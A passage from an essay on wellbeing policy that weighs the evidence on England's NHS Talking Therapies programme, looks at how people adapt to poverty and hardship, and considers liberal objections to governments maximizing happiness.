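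National recovery rates have stayed very close to the 50% target, at 50.2% in 2021–22 and 50.1% in 2025–26, which could raise suspicions that the figures are manipulated. However, NHS England put the rate for December 2025 at only 48.6%, a shortfall that a service manipulating its figures would presumably have avoided. The reliable recovery rate is only two or three percentage points below the ordinary recovery rate, so few patients count as recovered after a trivial change.

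This doesn't rule out manipulation. If a patient's score genuinely fell from 20 to 10 and the therapist then nudged it to 9, both figures would rise by one. The average fall in scores is harder to distort, because the nudge adds only one point to that patient's fall. That is another reason to trust the waiting-list result more than the recovery rate.

### Did patients go back to work?

The pilots seemed to confirm the economic case. The share of patients in work and not on sick pay rose by 4 percentage points in Doncaster and 10 in Newham. Clark and colleagues noted that the Doncaster figure matched the 2007 assumption.

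This was weak support, partly because only 27% of Doncaster patients and 54% of Newham patients gave employment details before and after treatment, and these patients had improved more than the rest. The savings were also supposed to come largely from people leaving benefits, but among the patients who gave details, the number on benefits rose during treatment, from 141 to 144 in Doncaster and from 43 to 44 in Newham. Most of the additional people working in Doncaster had been on sick pay, so they already had jobs.

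The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has since published a far better study of this question, *The impact of NHS Talking Therapies on monthly employee pay* (2024). It linked therapy records to tax records for 842,127 people aged 25 to 60. The study compared 593,300 people who completed treatment with 248,827 who dropped out, and followed them for up to seven years. It gave more weight to dropouts who resembled the completers in age, education, job and other recorded characteristics.

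| | Expected in 2007 | Found by ONS |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in employment rate | 4 points, on average over two years | 1.5 points at most, in year seven |
| Rise in monthly pay | about £41, on average over two years | £17 at most, in year two |

The £41 is £1,000 in pay for one extra month's work, spread over 24 months. It is in 2007 prices and the £17 is in 2023 prices, so the gap is wider in real terms. Unemployed people who were looking for work gained more, with rises of up to 3.1 percentage points in employment and £63 in monthly pay.

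In *The effect of adult psychological therapies on employment and earnings*, the journal version of the same analysis, Rzepnicka, Sharland and colleagues (2026) calculated that therapy puts about 10,000 more people in work each year. If each year's gain lasted seven years, about 70,000 more people would be in work at any one time, whereas Layard and colleagues had expected 160,000 fewer people on benefits.

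The Treasury would not get its money back within two years on these figures. Even if the full 1.5 points applied from the start, a patient would work 0.36 extra months in that time, worth £270 at the 2007 rate of £750 a month. Over five years the patient would work 0.9 extra months, worth £675, and modest savings elsewhere in the NHS could cover the remaining £75 of the £750 cost. The promise of repayment within five years might therefore be roughly right, but only on generous assumptions.

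The true effect could be larger than ONS found, because the people who dropped out had already had 4.5 sessions on average. If those sessions helped, the comparison understates the benefit. The true effect could also be smaller, because some people drop out over a crisis in their lives that tax and census records wouldn't show. Studies elsewhere don't settle the question. Rzepnicka and colleagues report that a randomized trial of a similar service in Norway found effects more than twice as large, while a study of one in Denmark found no effect on work.

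Some evidence also suggests that the people who return to work are often not the ones on benefits. *Availability of psychological therapies and workforce participation* (Dodd, Francetic and colleagues, 2026) compared areas of England using survey data on 535,068 people. Where services offered one more appointment per referral, the gap in workforce participation between people with and without long-term mental health problems was 0.92 points smaller. The difference seemed to come from people who weren't claiming benefits. The survey didn't record who had therapy, so other differences between areas could be responsible, but the result fits what happened in the pilots.

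When Disability News Service asked the Department for Work and Pensions whether such tiny gains justified the money, a spokesperson said the department was confident that the service helps people at risk of falling out of work. That is probably true for some of them, but it is a much weaker claim than the one used to secure the funding.

### Adding employment advisers

Layard and colleagues had always wanted therapy to come with help finding work. The NHS began piloting employment advisers in the programme in 2018, and 64,374 people who finished treatment in 2025–26 had seen one.

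ONS matched people who saw an employment adviser with similar patients in areas that didn't yet have advisers. It published the results in *The impact of employment advisors in NHS Talking Therapies on employee earnings* (2026) and *The impact of employment advisors in NHS Talking Therapies on benefits receipt* (2026). The figures below show how much seeing an adviser added to the effect of therapy after three years.

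| When therapy started | In paid work | Monthly earnings | On any benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not working | +4.7 points | +£105 | −2.7 points |
| Employed and working | −3.7 points | −£160 | +4.2 points |

For people out of work, therapy with an adviser seems to help more than therapy alone. The losses among people with jobs are harder to explain. An adviser might help someone leave a job that is making her ill, which would lower her pay but could still be good for her. More likely, many of those who ask for an adviser are already in trouble at work, which ONS had no data on. The results for people out of work could be skewed in a similar way, since those who want an adviser may also be keener to find a job. Only 8.3% of patients saw an adviser where one was available, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen if everyone did.

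### Is this a success for happiness policy?

The programme has treated many people who would otherwise have had no therapy, and most of them got better partly because of it. A government could have funded it on health grounds alone. Layard and colleagues estimated that each treated person gains 0.11 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). At £30,000 per QALY, the top of what NICE usually accepted, that is worth £3,300, more than four times the cost of the therapy. Even if the health gain were half as large, the therapy would be worth paying for without any savings on welfare benefits.

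Measuring the benefit in happiness leads to the same decision. Each patient was expected to gain a little over half a year of good health, and recovering from depression adds about 0.7 points of life satisfaction. That makes roughly 0.4 WELLBYs, or about £5,000 at the Treasury's later value. A health official and a happiness maximizer would both fund the therapy, so its success isn't evidence for either goal over the other. The WELLBY figure also can't be confirmed directly from the programme's headline results, which track symptoms rather than life satisfaction.

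Happiness research did help start the programme. The 2007 paper begins by claiming that mental illness causes as much misery in Britain as poverty, and Layard supported this claim with survey data on life satisfaction. This is a good argument for looking at such data when deciding which problems deserve attention, and a government can do this without making happiness its only goal.

A real test of that goal would be a choice on which health officials and happiness officials disagreed, or one that forced ministers to give up something else they valued, such as a new railway, to pay for therapy. Layard and Clark told the government that it wouldn't have to give up anything, because the therapy would pay for itself.

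## If people get used to hardship, does a happiness target neglect them?

England's therapy programme can only help people who come forward and report that they are suffering. Some people in bad conditions never do, because they have got used to those conditions or never expected anything better. A government that relies on reported happiness might conclude that these people need little help.

### Satisfied with very little

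The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in *The Standard of Living* (1985), describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who is satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or social pressure. Sen doesn't believe that this man is doing well. He thinks happiness is valuable, but not the only thing that matters in judging how well someone lives. He thinks people's wants are a poor guide too, because those at the bottom of society often lack the courage to want what others take for granted. Sen would look instead at people's "capabilities", meaning what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can feed themselves properly or appear in public without shame.

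In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives examples from India, including a woman called Jayamma. She worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and were never promoted. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she had to support the children, and she also did all the housework. She didn't protest or even think this was wrong; she saw it as just how things were.

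Nussbaum also repeats figures that Sen used, from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did. Indian widows tended to be especially badly fed and unhealthy, so officials who sent doctors wherever people complained most would probably have sent them to the wrong group. The survey asked about health rather than happiness. Some widows may also have known they were ill but not wanted to tell a stranger, though a government that relies on surveys would be misled either way.

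### Three ways of getting used to hardship

Suppose a girl has to leave school at twelve to work. She could get used to it in three ways:

- Her feelings fade. She is miserable at first, but after a year she rarely thinks about school. She would still go back if she could.
- Her aspirations fall. She once hoped to become a nurse. Now she hopes for steady work, and judges her life by whether she has it.
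- Her preferences change. She decides that school is a waste of time, and turns down a place when someone offers her one.

If the girl's feelings about leaving school have faded, her happiness survey answers are accurate, and leaving has hurt her less than an outsider would expect. But as Sen points out, people can learn to be happy without something and still value it. The girl would still say that she has lost something, even though the loss no longer makes her less happy.

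If her aspirations have fallen, she may rate her life at 7 because she has a job, even though she is tired and anxious every day. Questions about how she felt yesterday would reveal a problem that the life satisfaction question misses.

If her preferences have changed, neither her ratings nor her choices reveal the loss. Economists who judge people's welfare by their choices will therefore miss it too.

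These are hard to tell apart using survey answers, and the girl might also be using the scale differently, as discussed earlier.

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), was mainly concerned with changed preferences. His title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A government that cares only about satisfying wants would see no harm in keeping the grapes from the fox. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a bad reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. He argues that people form them without noticing, unlike the wants of someone who deliberately trains himself to live simply.

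Nussbaum thinks this definition includes too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she sees nothing wrong with giving that up. She also thinks it leaves out many of the most important cases, because the fox wanted the grapes before he rejected them, while many women learn from birth not to want an education or equal pay. Nussbaum explains why Jayamma's acceptance is a problem and giving up on opera isn't by relying on a list of things that everyone has a right to, such as nourishment and physical safety. Anyone who rejects the list can also reject her judgement of Jayamma's life.

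Better information might correct some adaptive preferences without such a list. The girl might want to go back to school if she knew how much more educated women earn. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires in roughly this way, by repeatedly confronting people with the facts and keeping only the desires that survive. Nussbaum doubts that facts are enough. She argues that Brandt has to rely on his own values to reach the conclusions he likes, such as that people shouldn't care much about their parents' approval. Her criticism seems right for Jayamma, who already knew that the men earned more.

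### Do people get used to being poor?

Psychologists call the fading of feelings hedonic adaptation. In 1978 Philip Brickman and two colleagues reported that lottery winners were about as satisfied with their lives as people who hadn't won. But their sample was small, and the much larger Swedish lottery study described earlier found a gain that lasted 20 years. A review chapter, *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, concludes that wellbeing is stable for most people but that lasting changes are possible.

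Some hardships are easier to get used to than others. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) reports that studies following the same people for years show satisfaction recovering after many life events, but not during unemployment. The long-term unemployed are about as dissatisfied as people who have just lost their jobs. The evidence on disability is less clear. Most earlier studies of events such as disability, serious illness and divorce found that happiness recovers over time, but Layard and De Neve include chronic pain among the hardships that are hard or impossible to get used to.

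Clark and colleagues looked for adaptation to poverty in German survey data from 1985 to 2012, which covered almost 54,000 people, most of them interviewed more than once. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. They compared each person's life satisfaction while poor with their satisfaction at other times, which avoids the problem of people using the scale differently.

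Someone just below the poverty line was 0.138 points less satisfied on the 0 to 10 scale than when not poor. Deeper poverty was worse. For someone on half the poverty-line income, the loss was:

0.138 + (0.5 × 0.429) = 0.35 points

To test for adaptation, Clark and colleagues used 8,115 cases in which they could see when a person first became poor. In the first year of poverty, satisfaction was about 0.2 to 0.3 points below its earlier level, and it stayed about that far below in later years. The only clear recovery was among women who had been poor for five years or more. This came from those who were over 60 when they became poor, and may reflect recovery from being widowed.

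Clark and colleagues also checked whether unemployment, which people don't get used to, could explain the result. Fewer than one in ten of the people who became poor had just lost their jobs, and their satisfaction recovered more than the others', probably because many found work again while still poor. Those who became poor as they became disabled showed no steady recovery, though there were too few of them for precise estimates. The researchers also tested whether the pattern arose because the people who coped best had escaped poverty quickly and dropped out of the figures for later years, but it was the same when they left out everyone who was poor for only a short time.

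These results contradict the idea that poor people in a rich country soon become content. But they are weak evidence about Sen's man or Jayamma. The test for adaptation left out anyone already poor when they joined the survey, because the researchers couldn't tell how long they had been poor. The people it covers had once been better off, and their real incomes had fallen by more than 40% on average. Someone who has been poor since birth has no better period to compare with, so this method can't show whether low expectations have raised her answers all along.

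### New houses for slum families

Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied people who had been very poor for much longer. The charity TECHO was building prefabricated houses for families in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. Many of these families had dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic. The new houses measured 18 square metres and had raised floors, solid walls and tin roofs, but no kitchen, bathroom or running water. Each house cost less than $1,000, and the family paid a tenth of that.

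TECHO couldn't afford a house for everyone, so it held a lottery among 2,373 eligible households in 74 settlements. It offered houses to 57% of them, and more than 85% of those accepted. The researchers later asked all the families how satisfied they were. By then, the families who got houses had lived in them for about 24 months in the settlements where TECHO started first, and about 16 months in the others.

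| Satisfied with | Families not offered a house | Difference after 16 months | Difference after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | +20 points | +8 points |
| Floor | 37% | +20 | +15 |
| Walls | 30% | +29 | +13 |
| Roof | 32% | +29 | +17 |
| Protection from rain | 29% | +25 | +13 |

After eight more months in the house, families had lost 60% of their gain in satisfaction with quality of life. Interviewers inspected the houses and found that they had hardly deteriorated, so families were evidently getting less satisfaction from housing of nearly the same quality.

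The fall is less certain than the initial gain. TECHO used a lottery to choose which families to offer houses to, but not which settlements to build in first, so the 16-month and 24-month results come from different places, although these looked alike before building started. Many families without new houses in El Salvador also didn't answer the question about quality of life, so the researchers cautiously counted 84 of the missing answers as "satisfied". Without that adjustment, the gain still shrinks over time in much the same way, from 26 points to 10.

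In a later summary of the study, Galiani and colleagues (2017) used a statistical model to forecast that the whole gain would disappear after 28 months. That forecast depends on how the decline continues, and they had measured the gain at only two times. If the gain kept falling by 1.5 percentage points a month, it would be gone after about 29 months. But if it kept shrinking by the same proportion, roughly 11% a month, about 5 percentage points would be left at 28 months.

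In *Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) found that families who lost the lottery were at first keener to improve their homes than families who had been offered new ones. But they didn't invest more in their houses, and eight months later that difference in aspirations had disappeared. They may have wanted what their neighbours had and then given up on it. The difference could also have disappeared because families in the new houses had started to want something better.

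### Do the rich adapt too?

Critics argue that if poor people get used to hardship, a happiness target will lead the government to do too little about it. Layard and De Neve reply that rich people get used to their good fortune as well. If the government takes money from the rich and gives it to the poor, the poor will gain less happiness than expected, but the rich will also lose less. Layard and De Neve conclude that adaptation hardly affects the case for redistribution.

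This is right if both sides adapt equally. Suppose a transfer from a rich person to a poor person at first raises the poor person's life satisfaction by 0.4 points and lowers the rich person's by 0.1.

| How much of the effect fades | Poor person's lasting gain | Rich person's lasting loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| Half for both | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| 90% for the poor person, 30% for the rich person | 0.04 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

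When both effects fade by half, the gain is still four times the loss. But if the poor person adapts much more than the rich person, the transfer lowers total happiness in the long run. In this example, it raises the total only if:

0.4 × share of the gain that lasts > 0.1 × share of the loss that lasts

If the rich person never gets used to the loss, more than a quarter of the poor person's gain has to last. In the slum study, 40% of the gain measured at 16 months remained at 24 months. That would be enough if it lasted, but the researchers forecast that the gain would later disappear completely.

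A new house is different from extra income, however, and there is some evidence that people don't get used to changes in income at all. Layard and De Neve say in a footnote that there is little evidence of adaptation to income once you account for comparisons with other people. This is a better defence than their main reply, because if the poor don't adapt, it doesn't matter whether the rich do. Clark and colleagues also found that people whose incomes fell didn't seem to get used to it, whether or not the fall made them poor. A fall into poverty reduced satisfaction about twice as much as other falls in income, which also supports redistribution. But other researchers, using the same German survey, found that people fully adapt to changes in income within four years. Most of those changes probably didn't involve poverty, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

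Even if rich and poor people adapt equally, adaptation can affect how the government spends its money. Suppose it could use the rich person's tax either to support a poor person, who gains 0.4 points at first, or to treat someone's chronic pain, which adds a permanent 0.3. The rich person loses the same amount either way. Without adaptation, the government should help the poor person. If half of that person's gain fades, only 0.2 points remain, and the government should treat the pain instead.

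Layard and De Neve would welcome this result. They want governments to give high priority to hardships that people can't get used to, including chronic pain, mental pain, imprisonment, indignity and unbearable noise. According to *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, some people take adaptation to show that welfare policies are futile. That goes too far, since some gains last and even temporary ones have some value. Sen would object to both conclusions, because the poor person's extra income buys as much food in the fifth year as in the first, whether or not it still makes her happier.

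### When progress makes people less satisfied

Adaptation can also work in reverse, when people start to expect more and become less satisfied with what they have. Nussbaum visited a village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, where the women were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They hadn't thought of themselves as malnourished or their surroundings as unhealthy until a government programme taught them to question these conditions. Afterwards they were much more discontented, and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food.

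If a survey had measured only the women's discontent, the programme would have looked like a failure. A survey of life satisfaction might have given a different result, because Nussbaum also reports that the women were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have gone back to their old lives. Her evidence comes from conversations, so nobody knows how the women would have rated their lives. But if their ratings had fallen, a government that wanted only to raise ratings would have had a reason to cancel the programme.

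Surveys have found something similar among people who are better off. Carol Graham, an economist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, calls them "frustrated achievers". In *Frustrated Achievers*, Graham and Pettinato (2001) found that many of the people in Peru and Russia whose incomes had risen most described their situation negatively. Brookings' *Frustrated Achievers, Protests, and Unhappiness in 3 Charts* describes such people as typically close to the middle of the income range, more educated than average, and less satisfied with their lives than most.

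One explanation is that they had begun to compare themselves with richer people. Graham and Pettinato also blame unstable economies, in which people who have gained a lot can quickly lose it. If a family lies awake worrying about the next crisis, a happiness target would rightly count that distress. But if the family is dissatisfied only because it now hopes to send a daughter to university, its lower rating may be a sign of progress. The dissatisfaction could also have come first, since unhappy people may work harder to get ahead.

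### Treating the person or the conditions

Adaptation may also tempt governments to change how people feel about their conditions rather than the conditions themselves. In *Learning Normative Lessons From Behavioural Public Policy for Well-Being Public Policy*, Fabian warns that anxiety therapy might be cheaper and easier to provide than affordable housing. This could happen without governments deliberately lowering people's aspirations, which a later section discusses.

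Therapy in England was expected to produce roughly 0.4 WELLBYs for £750, or about 530 per £1 million. Suppose repairing a damp flat costs £10,000. To do as well as therapy, the repair would have to produce about 5.3 WELLBYs. A family of four could reach that in under three years if each of them gained half a point and the gain lasted. But if the gain halved every year, they would never get there:

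2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 WELLBYs

The government would then pay for therapy and leave the flat damp. That might be the right decision if the damp were only unpleasant, but not if it were slowly damaging the children's lungs. Life satisfaction surveys would record the damage only once it made somebody less satisfied, perhaps many years later. Therapy may also be a poor substitute for better conditions, since patients in poorer parts of England gained less from it.

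How much a happiness target neglects people in hardship therefore depends on the hardship. It shouldn't overlook people who lose their jobs or fall into poverty in a country like Germany, because they stay dissatisfied for as long as they are unemployed or poor. It is more likely to neglect people who have been deprived all their lives, and to undervalue improvements that people soon take for granted. A government can reduce these risks by measuring nutrition, schooling and violence directly, without waiting for complaints. It can also ask people who have lived both with and without an improvement, like the women in Andhra Pradesh, which they prefer. But if it acts on their answers even when satisfaction has fallen, it is no longer simply maximizing happiness.

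## Is it the state's business how people feel?

Some critics think that maximizing happiness is not the government's job, even if it could measure happiness perfectly and never overlooked people in hardship. They give three main reasons. Citizens disagree about what a good life is, so a state that ranks policies by one answer takes sides. People should be free to pursue happiness in their own way, or to fail at it. And a happiness target lets experts settle questions that the public should debate.

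Critics often combine these two objections in a complaint about the "nanny state", but either can apply without the other. If voters ban gambling in a referendum to protect gamblers from themselves, the ban is paternalistic, but no expert imposed it. If economists use a formula to divide grants among museums, they may be taking a decision away from the public, but they aren't interfering with anyone's choices.

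### Neutrality between ways of life

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1978 that a government treats its citizens as equals only if its decisions are, as far as possible, independent of any particular view of what gives value to life. Rawls gave a further reason in *Political Liberalism* (1993). People who think carefully and in good faith will keep disagreeing about religion and morality for as long as they are free to, and a state could make them agree only by force. Philosophers call the resulting principle liberal neutrality. The argument against a happiness target is:

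1. Reasonable citizens disagree about what makes a life good.
2. The state should not justify its policies by a view of the good life that some reasonable citizens reject.
3. The view that a life is good to the extent that the person living it is satisfied is one that some reasonable citizens reject.
4. So the state should not choose policies by how satisfied they make people.

Nussbaum's essay "Who Is the Happy Warrior?" (2008) supports the third premise. The title comes from Wordsworth's poem about a soldier who lives well because he is brave and loyal, even in pain and danger. She argues that some good lives aren't satisfied ones. A woman who has campaigned for years against cruel prisons may be angry and frustrated, and would think less of herself if she felt content while prisoners suffered. If she rates her life at 4 and her complacent neighbour rates his at 9, a government that maximizes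 measured happiness would count his life as the more successful one.

Rawls had made a related criticism in 1982, arguing that a shared index of satisfaction treats citizens as "bare persons", ready to exchange their convictions for any others that would satisfy them more. The campaigner would be more satisfied if she stopped caring about prisons, but she wouldn't see that as an improvement.

Advocates reply that the life satisfaction question lets people apply their own standards. *Be Happy* (Fabian and Pykett, 2021) quotes one group of advocates who call the measure "democratic" for this reason. The question doesn't mention pleasure or success, so a campaigner who judges her life by its courage can answer 9. If everyone answers by their own standards, the state isn't imposing any view of the good life.

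That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the survey measures only pleasure, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. The campaigner may admire her life and still be dissatisfied with it, and the survey measures only satisfaction. Fabian and Pykett also point out that researchers don't ask people why they gave the answer they did. Instead, researchers choose a list of possible causes, such as income, health and marriage, and estimate how much each one matters. This is sensible, since people are often wrong about what affects them, but it means the data leave out people's reasons for their answers, even though their own standards influence the number.

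*Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that institutions shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives. If so, a school system that taught pupils to expect little could later get credit for how satisfied they were.

Another reply is that no government is neutral, because every budget favours some goods. A council that pays for a swimming pool instead of a concert hall helps swimmers more than music lovers. This is true, but Dworkin and Rawls cared more about the reasons for a policy than its effects. A monk and a banker both need clean water, so a state can provide it without deciding which of them lives better. Rawls also applied his strictest limits only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. He accepted that ordinary decisions, such as funding museums, could appeal to a wider range of values. Neutrality is therefore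 a strong objection to making happiness the purpose of government, but a weak one to a council that considers happiness when choosing between two parks.

### Leaving people to pursue their own happiness

In a lecture in Paris in 1819, the French writer and politician Benjamin Constant warned that rulers would offer to take charge of their citizens' happiness. He wanted governments to confine themselves to being just, and added, "We shall assume the responsibility of being happy for ourselves." Mill turned this attitude into a principle in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that the state may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and never just for the person's own good, though people may still argue or plead with him.

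The case against a happiness target runs as follows:

1. Adults usually know more about their own lives than officials do, and care more about them.
2. Choosing for oneself is valuable even when the choice turns out badly.
3. So the state should not override adults' choices for their own good.
4. A government that maximizes happiness will override them whenever doing so makes people happier.
5. So the government should not maximize happiness.

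Free-market critics put most weight on the first premise. The best-known collection of their arguments is *… and the Pursuit of Happiness*, edited by Philip Booth and published in 2012 by the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a London think tank. It calls the idea that governments simply maximize GDP a "straw man", since they have always had many objectives, and adds that explicit attempts to control GDP or speed up its growth have normally failed. If governments can't control GDP, they have little reason to expect to control happiness. In a press release for the book, the IEA also opposed public spending on collecting happiness data. Facchini (2022), in *Happiness and Public Spending*, goes further, describing the happiness metric as a form of social engineering that turns democracy into "pollo-cracy".

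The New Economics Foundation, a think tank that supports wellbeing policy, strongly disagreed in *Wellbeing and the Role of Government* (2012), though it found some of the objections interesting. The objection to collecting data is the weakest. A published figure doesn't force anyone to do anything, and people who think state intervention makes lives worse could use such figures to show it. The point about GDP is fair, but it also means that ministers have always made judgements about what is good for people, usually with less evidence than a happiness survey provides.

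### Would a happiness-seeking state protect freedom?

Layard and De Neve reject the fourth premise. They argue that freedom is hugely important to wellbeing, so a government that wanted people to be happy would constantly hold back from interfering and, wherever possible, offer opportunities that people could take or leave. They add that much of the worst misery comes from personal matters, such as mental illness, family relationships and work, and that a benevolent state is bound to help with these if it can do so cost-effectively.

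Mill would have had some sympathy, because he too defended liberty by pointing to its benefits. But he counted the development of a person's character among those benefits, and a satisfaction survey may not measure it.

The trouble with the reply is that it makes liberty depend on survey results. Suppose a country of one million adults is considering a ban on online gambling. The figures are invented and cover one year.

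| Who is affected | Number of people | Change in life satisfaction | WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem gamblers, who recover | 20,000 | +0.5 | +10,000 |
| Casual gamblers, who miss it | 200,000 | −0.02 | −4,000 |
| All adults, who feel slightly less free | 1,000,000 | −0.005 | −5,000 |

The total is +1,000, so the government should ban gambling. If the loss of freedom lowered each adult's rating by 0.01 points instead of 0.005, the total would be −4,000 and gambling should stay legal. The decision changes at 0.006 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a survey would need about 850,000 people living under a ban and another 850,000 without one to tell a difference that small from chance. In practice officials would have to guess, and they could probably choose a number that supported what they already wanted to do.

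People may also get used to less freedom, as they do to some hardships. In its World Poll, which many international comparisons use, Gallup asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. A woman who has never expected to choose her own husband might say that she is.

Advocates could adopt a firm rule against paternalism, like the rules for protecting rights discussed earlier, so that officials never calculated how a single ban would affect happiness. That would be safer, but the rule would need its own justification, and its total effect on happiness is even harder to estimate than the effect of one ban.

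Layard and De Neve are probably right that a happiness target wouldn't lead to constant meddling, since people dislike being bossed about and the target would take that dislike into account. But this argument can't satisfy someone who thinks adults are entitled to gamble, whatever the effect on measured happiness.

### Why stop at the age of 12?

Layard's proposals show how hard it is to set a limit on the state's role. In *Happiness*, he suggested banning advertising to children under 12, as Sweden does. Prospect's *Just don't call it paternalism* (2005), a review of the book, asks why he stopped there. If advertising makes people unhappy by drawing them into a pointless race to spend more, it harms adults too. The reviewer also asks why Layard thinks stable families are essential to happiness but accepts that the state has little role in adult relationships. The reviewer thinks happiness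 is a proper aim of policy and complains that Layard is too afraid of paternalism.

One answer is that children can't yet judge advertisements. Mill exempted children from his principle for a similar reason. But if freedom matters only because it makes people happier, adults' ability to judge for themselves isn't enough reason to allow advertising to them. Layard has to show that advertising makes them better off, perhaps by telling them about prices and paying for newspapers. If good evidence showed that a complete ban made adults happier, he would have no reason to oppose it.

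Layard could also say that he is preventing harm to others. He argues that one person's higher earnings make the neighbours feel inferior, much as a factory's smoke makes them cough, and he proposes using taxes to discourage excessive work. Mill accepted that people who do well in a competitive examination or an overcrowded profession disappoint their rivals, but he thought the rivals had no right to protection from this kind of harm. If envy counts as harm, the state could regulate almost anything a successful person does.

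Prospect quotes a third answer from Layard, that human irrationality has "no clear policy implication" because nobody knows which way it biases behaviour. The reviewer replies that sometimes the direction is clear. When several American companies automatically enrolled workers in a pension plan and let them opt out, instead of asking them to opt in, membership soared. If too few workers were saving for retirement, changing the default seems reasonable, and the reviewer thinks Layard should admit that this is paternalism.

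The pension default is a mild intervention, known as a nudge, because every worker can still refuse. Nudges are usually defended on the grounds that they help people do what they would want on reflection, and the pension default does this for a worker who means to save but never fills in the form. Fabian and Pykett argue that this defence doesn't apply to happiness policy. A government that pursues happiness may have to override what people want even after careful thought, such as a dying patient's wish to know her prognosis.

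### Experts in place of public debate

Singh and Alexandrova (2020), in *Happiness economics as technocracy*, wrote in reply to Frijters and colleagues. They value happiness, and they reject the assumption that only people who don't could object to the plan. They also reject the assumptions that governments should base policy on each factor's net effect on happiness, and that wellbeing policy should be technocratic and centralized. Their main argument comes down to this:

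1. What counts as wellbeing, and how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, are partly questions of value.
2. In a democracy, citizens should settle questions of value by debating them.
3. A technocratic happiness policy lets experts settle them, by choosing the measure, the possible causes and the weights.
4. So governments should not adopt a technocratic happiness policy.

A net gain in happiness can hide harm to individuals. Suppose a council closes a street to cars and average life satisfaction nearby rises by 0.02 points, but a disabled resident can no longer reach her front door by taxi. The survey average wouldn't show the council her problem or how to fix it. At a public meeting, she could explain the problem, and somebody might suggest giving taxis a permit.

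In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (2022), Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues call the technocratic approach the "social planner perspective". Their alternative, the "citizen's perspective", gives the public a larger part in defining and measuring wellbeing and in making the final decision. Fabian and colleagues don't want to apply it everywhere, and offer a framework for deciding when each approach is more suitable. In the 3:16 AM interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Alexandrova says that presenting wellbeing as easy to measure has won the field policymakers' attention, but has also brought with it an "undemocratic and simplistic" ideology.

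Advocates can reply that experts already run the budget, using a Treasury discount rate that nobody voted on. Public meetings are also a poor sample of the public, since retired homeowners have more time for them than cleaners on the night shift, and surveyors at least try to reach the cleaners. That is a strong reason to keep doing surveys but a weaker reason to let the results decide, because a cleaner who rates her happiness 6 hasn't said what she thinks about the street.

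Fabian and Pykett suggest that researchers use life satisfaction data to develop proposals, which citizens would then debate before the government acted. This would answer most of the technocracy objection. People may also value having a say whatever the outcome, a benefit called procedural utility (discussed in a later section). But citizens might reject the proposal that produces the most happiness, and a government that accepted their decision would no longer be maximizing happiness.

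### Going by what people value

Some philosophers think the state may promote wellbeing as long as it doesn't decide what wellbeing is. In 2015, Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius defended such a view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that governments should promote people's wellbeing as those people understand it, whether or not they are right. The view is pragmatic because it is a rule for governments, not a theory of wellbeing. A philosopher who believes that knowledge improves everyone's life, including the lives of people who don't care about it, could still agree that the state shouldn't force this opinion on people.

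Haybron and Tiberius distinguish what people value for their own lives from what they merely prefer. A smoker may want a cigarette now but care much more about living to see his grandchildren grow up. The state could justify helping him quit by appealing to what he values, even though his daily choices suggest otherwise. This view also suits the campaigner's case better than a happiness target does. If she cares more about prisons than about feeling satisfied, cheering her up doesn't necessarily make her life better by her own standards. Most people value happiness, so surveys would still be useful as evidence about one of the things they care about.

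Deferring to people's values is less help to Jayamma, the brick worker who accepted her low pay as normal. The government would have no reason to do anything for her unless she had deeper values that conflicted with her acceptance. *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* argues that this approach fails, as do several similar attempts to guide policy without a theory of the good life. Officials who defer to people's values still have to decide which of a person's attitudes count as real values, and how to compare a gain in what she values with a gain in what her neighbour values.

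### Wellbeing as something everyone needs

Wren-Lewis (2013), in *Well-Being as a Primary Good*, uses Rawls's own theory to give a different argument that wellbeing policy can be legitimate. Rawls thought the state could distribute primary goods, such as rights and income, because people need them whatever else they want from life. If wellbeing is also a primary good, a state can support it without favoring one view of how to live. The argument is most convincing for mental health. Someone too depressed to get out of bed can't easily run a business, raise a child or go to church, so nearly everyone has a reason to want treatment to be available.

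The argument that wellbeing is a primary good is much less convincing for high levels of satisfaction. Few plans require a person to rate her life at 9 instead of 8, and the campaigner might do less for prisoners if she were more satisfied. The argument therefore supports bringing everyone up to a decent level of wellbeing, but not maximizing the total. Even guaranteeing a decent level may go further than Rawls would, because he counted the "social bases" of self-respect as a primary good, meaning the conditions that allow people to respect themselves rather than the feeling itself. By analogy, the state might owe people access to a therapist but not a particular score on a questionnaire.

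### Fabian and Pykett's conditions

Fabian and Pykett are less concerned with what wellbeing is than with how governments promote it. They borrow the idea of a "boost", which teaches people a skill they can use for themselves, whereas a nudge changes the situation so that people choose differently. They set three conditions:

- **Capacity.** The policy teaches people something that lasts.
- **Empowerment.** It helps people understand and use their own psychology, without treating them as defective or blaming them for their circumstances.
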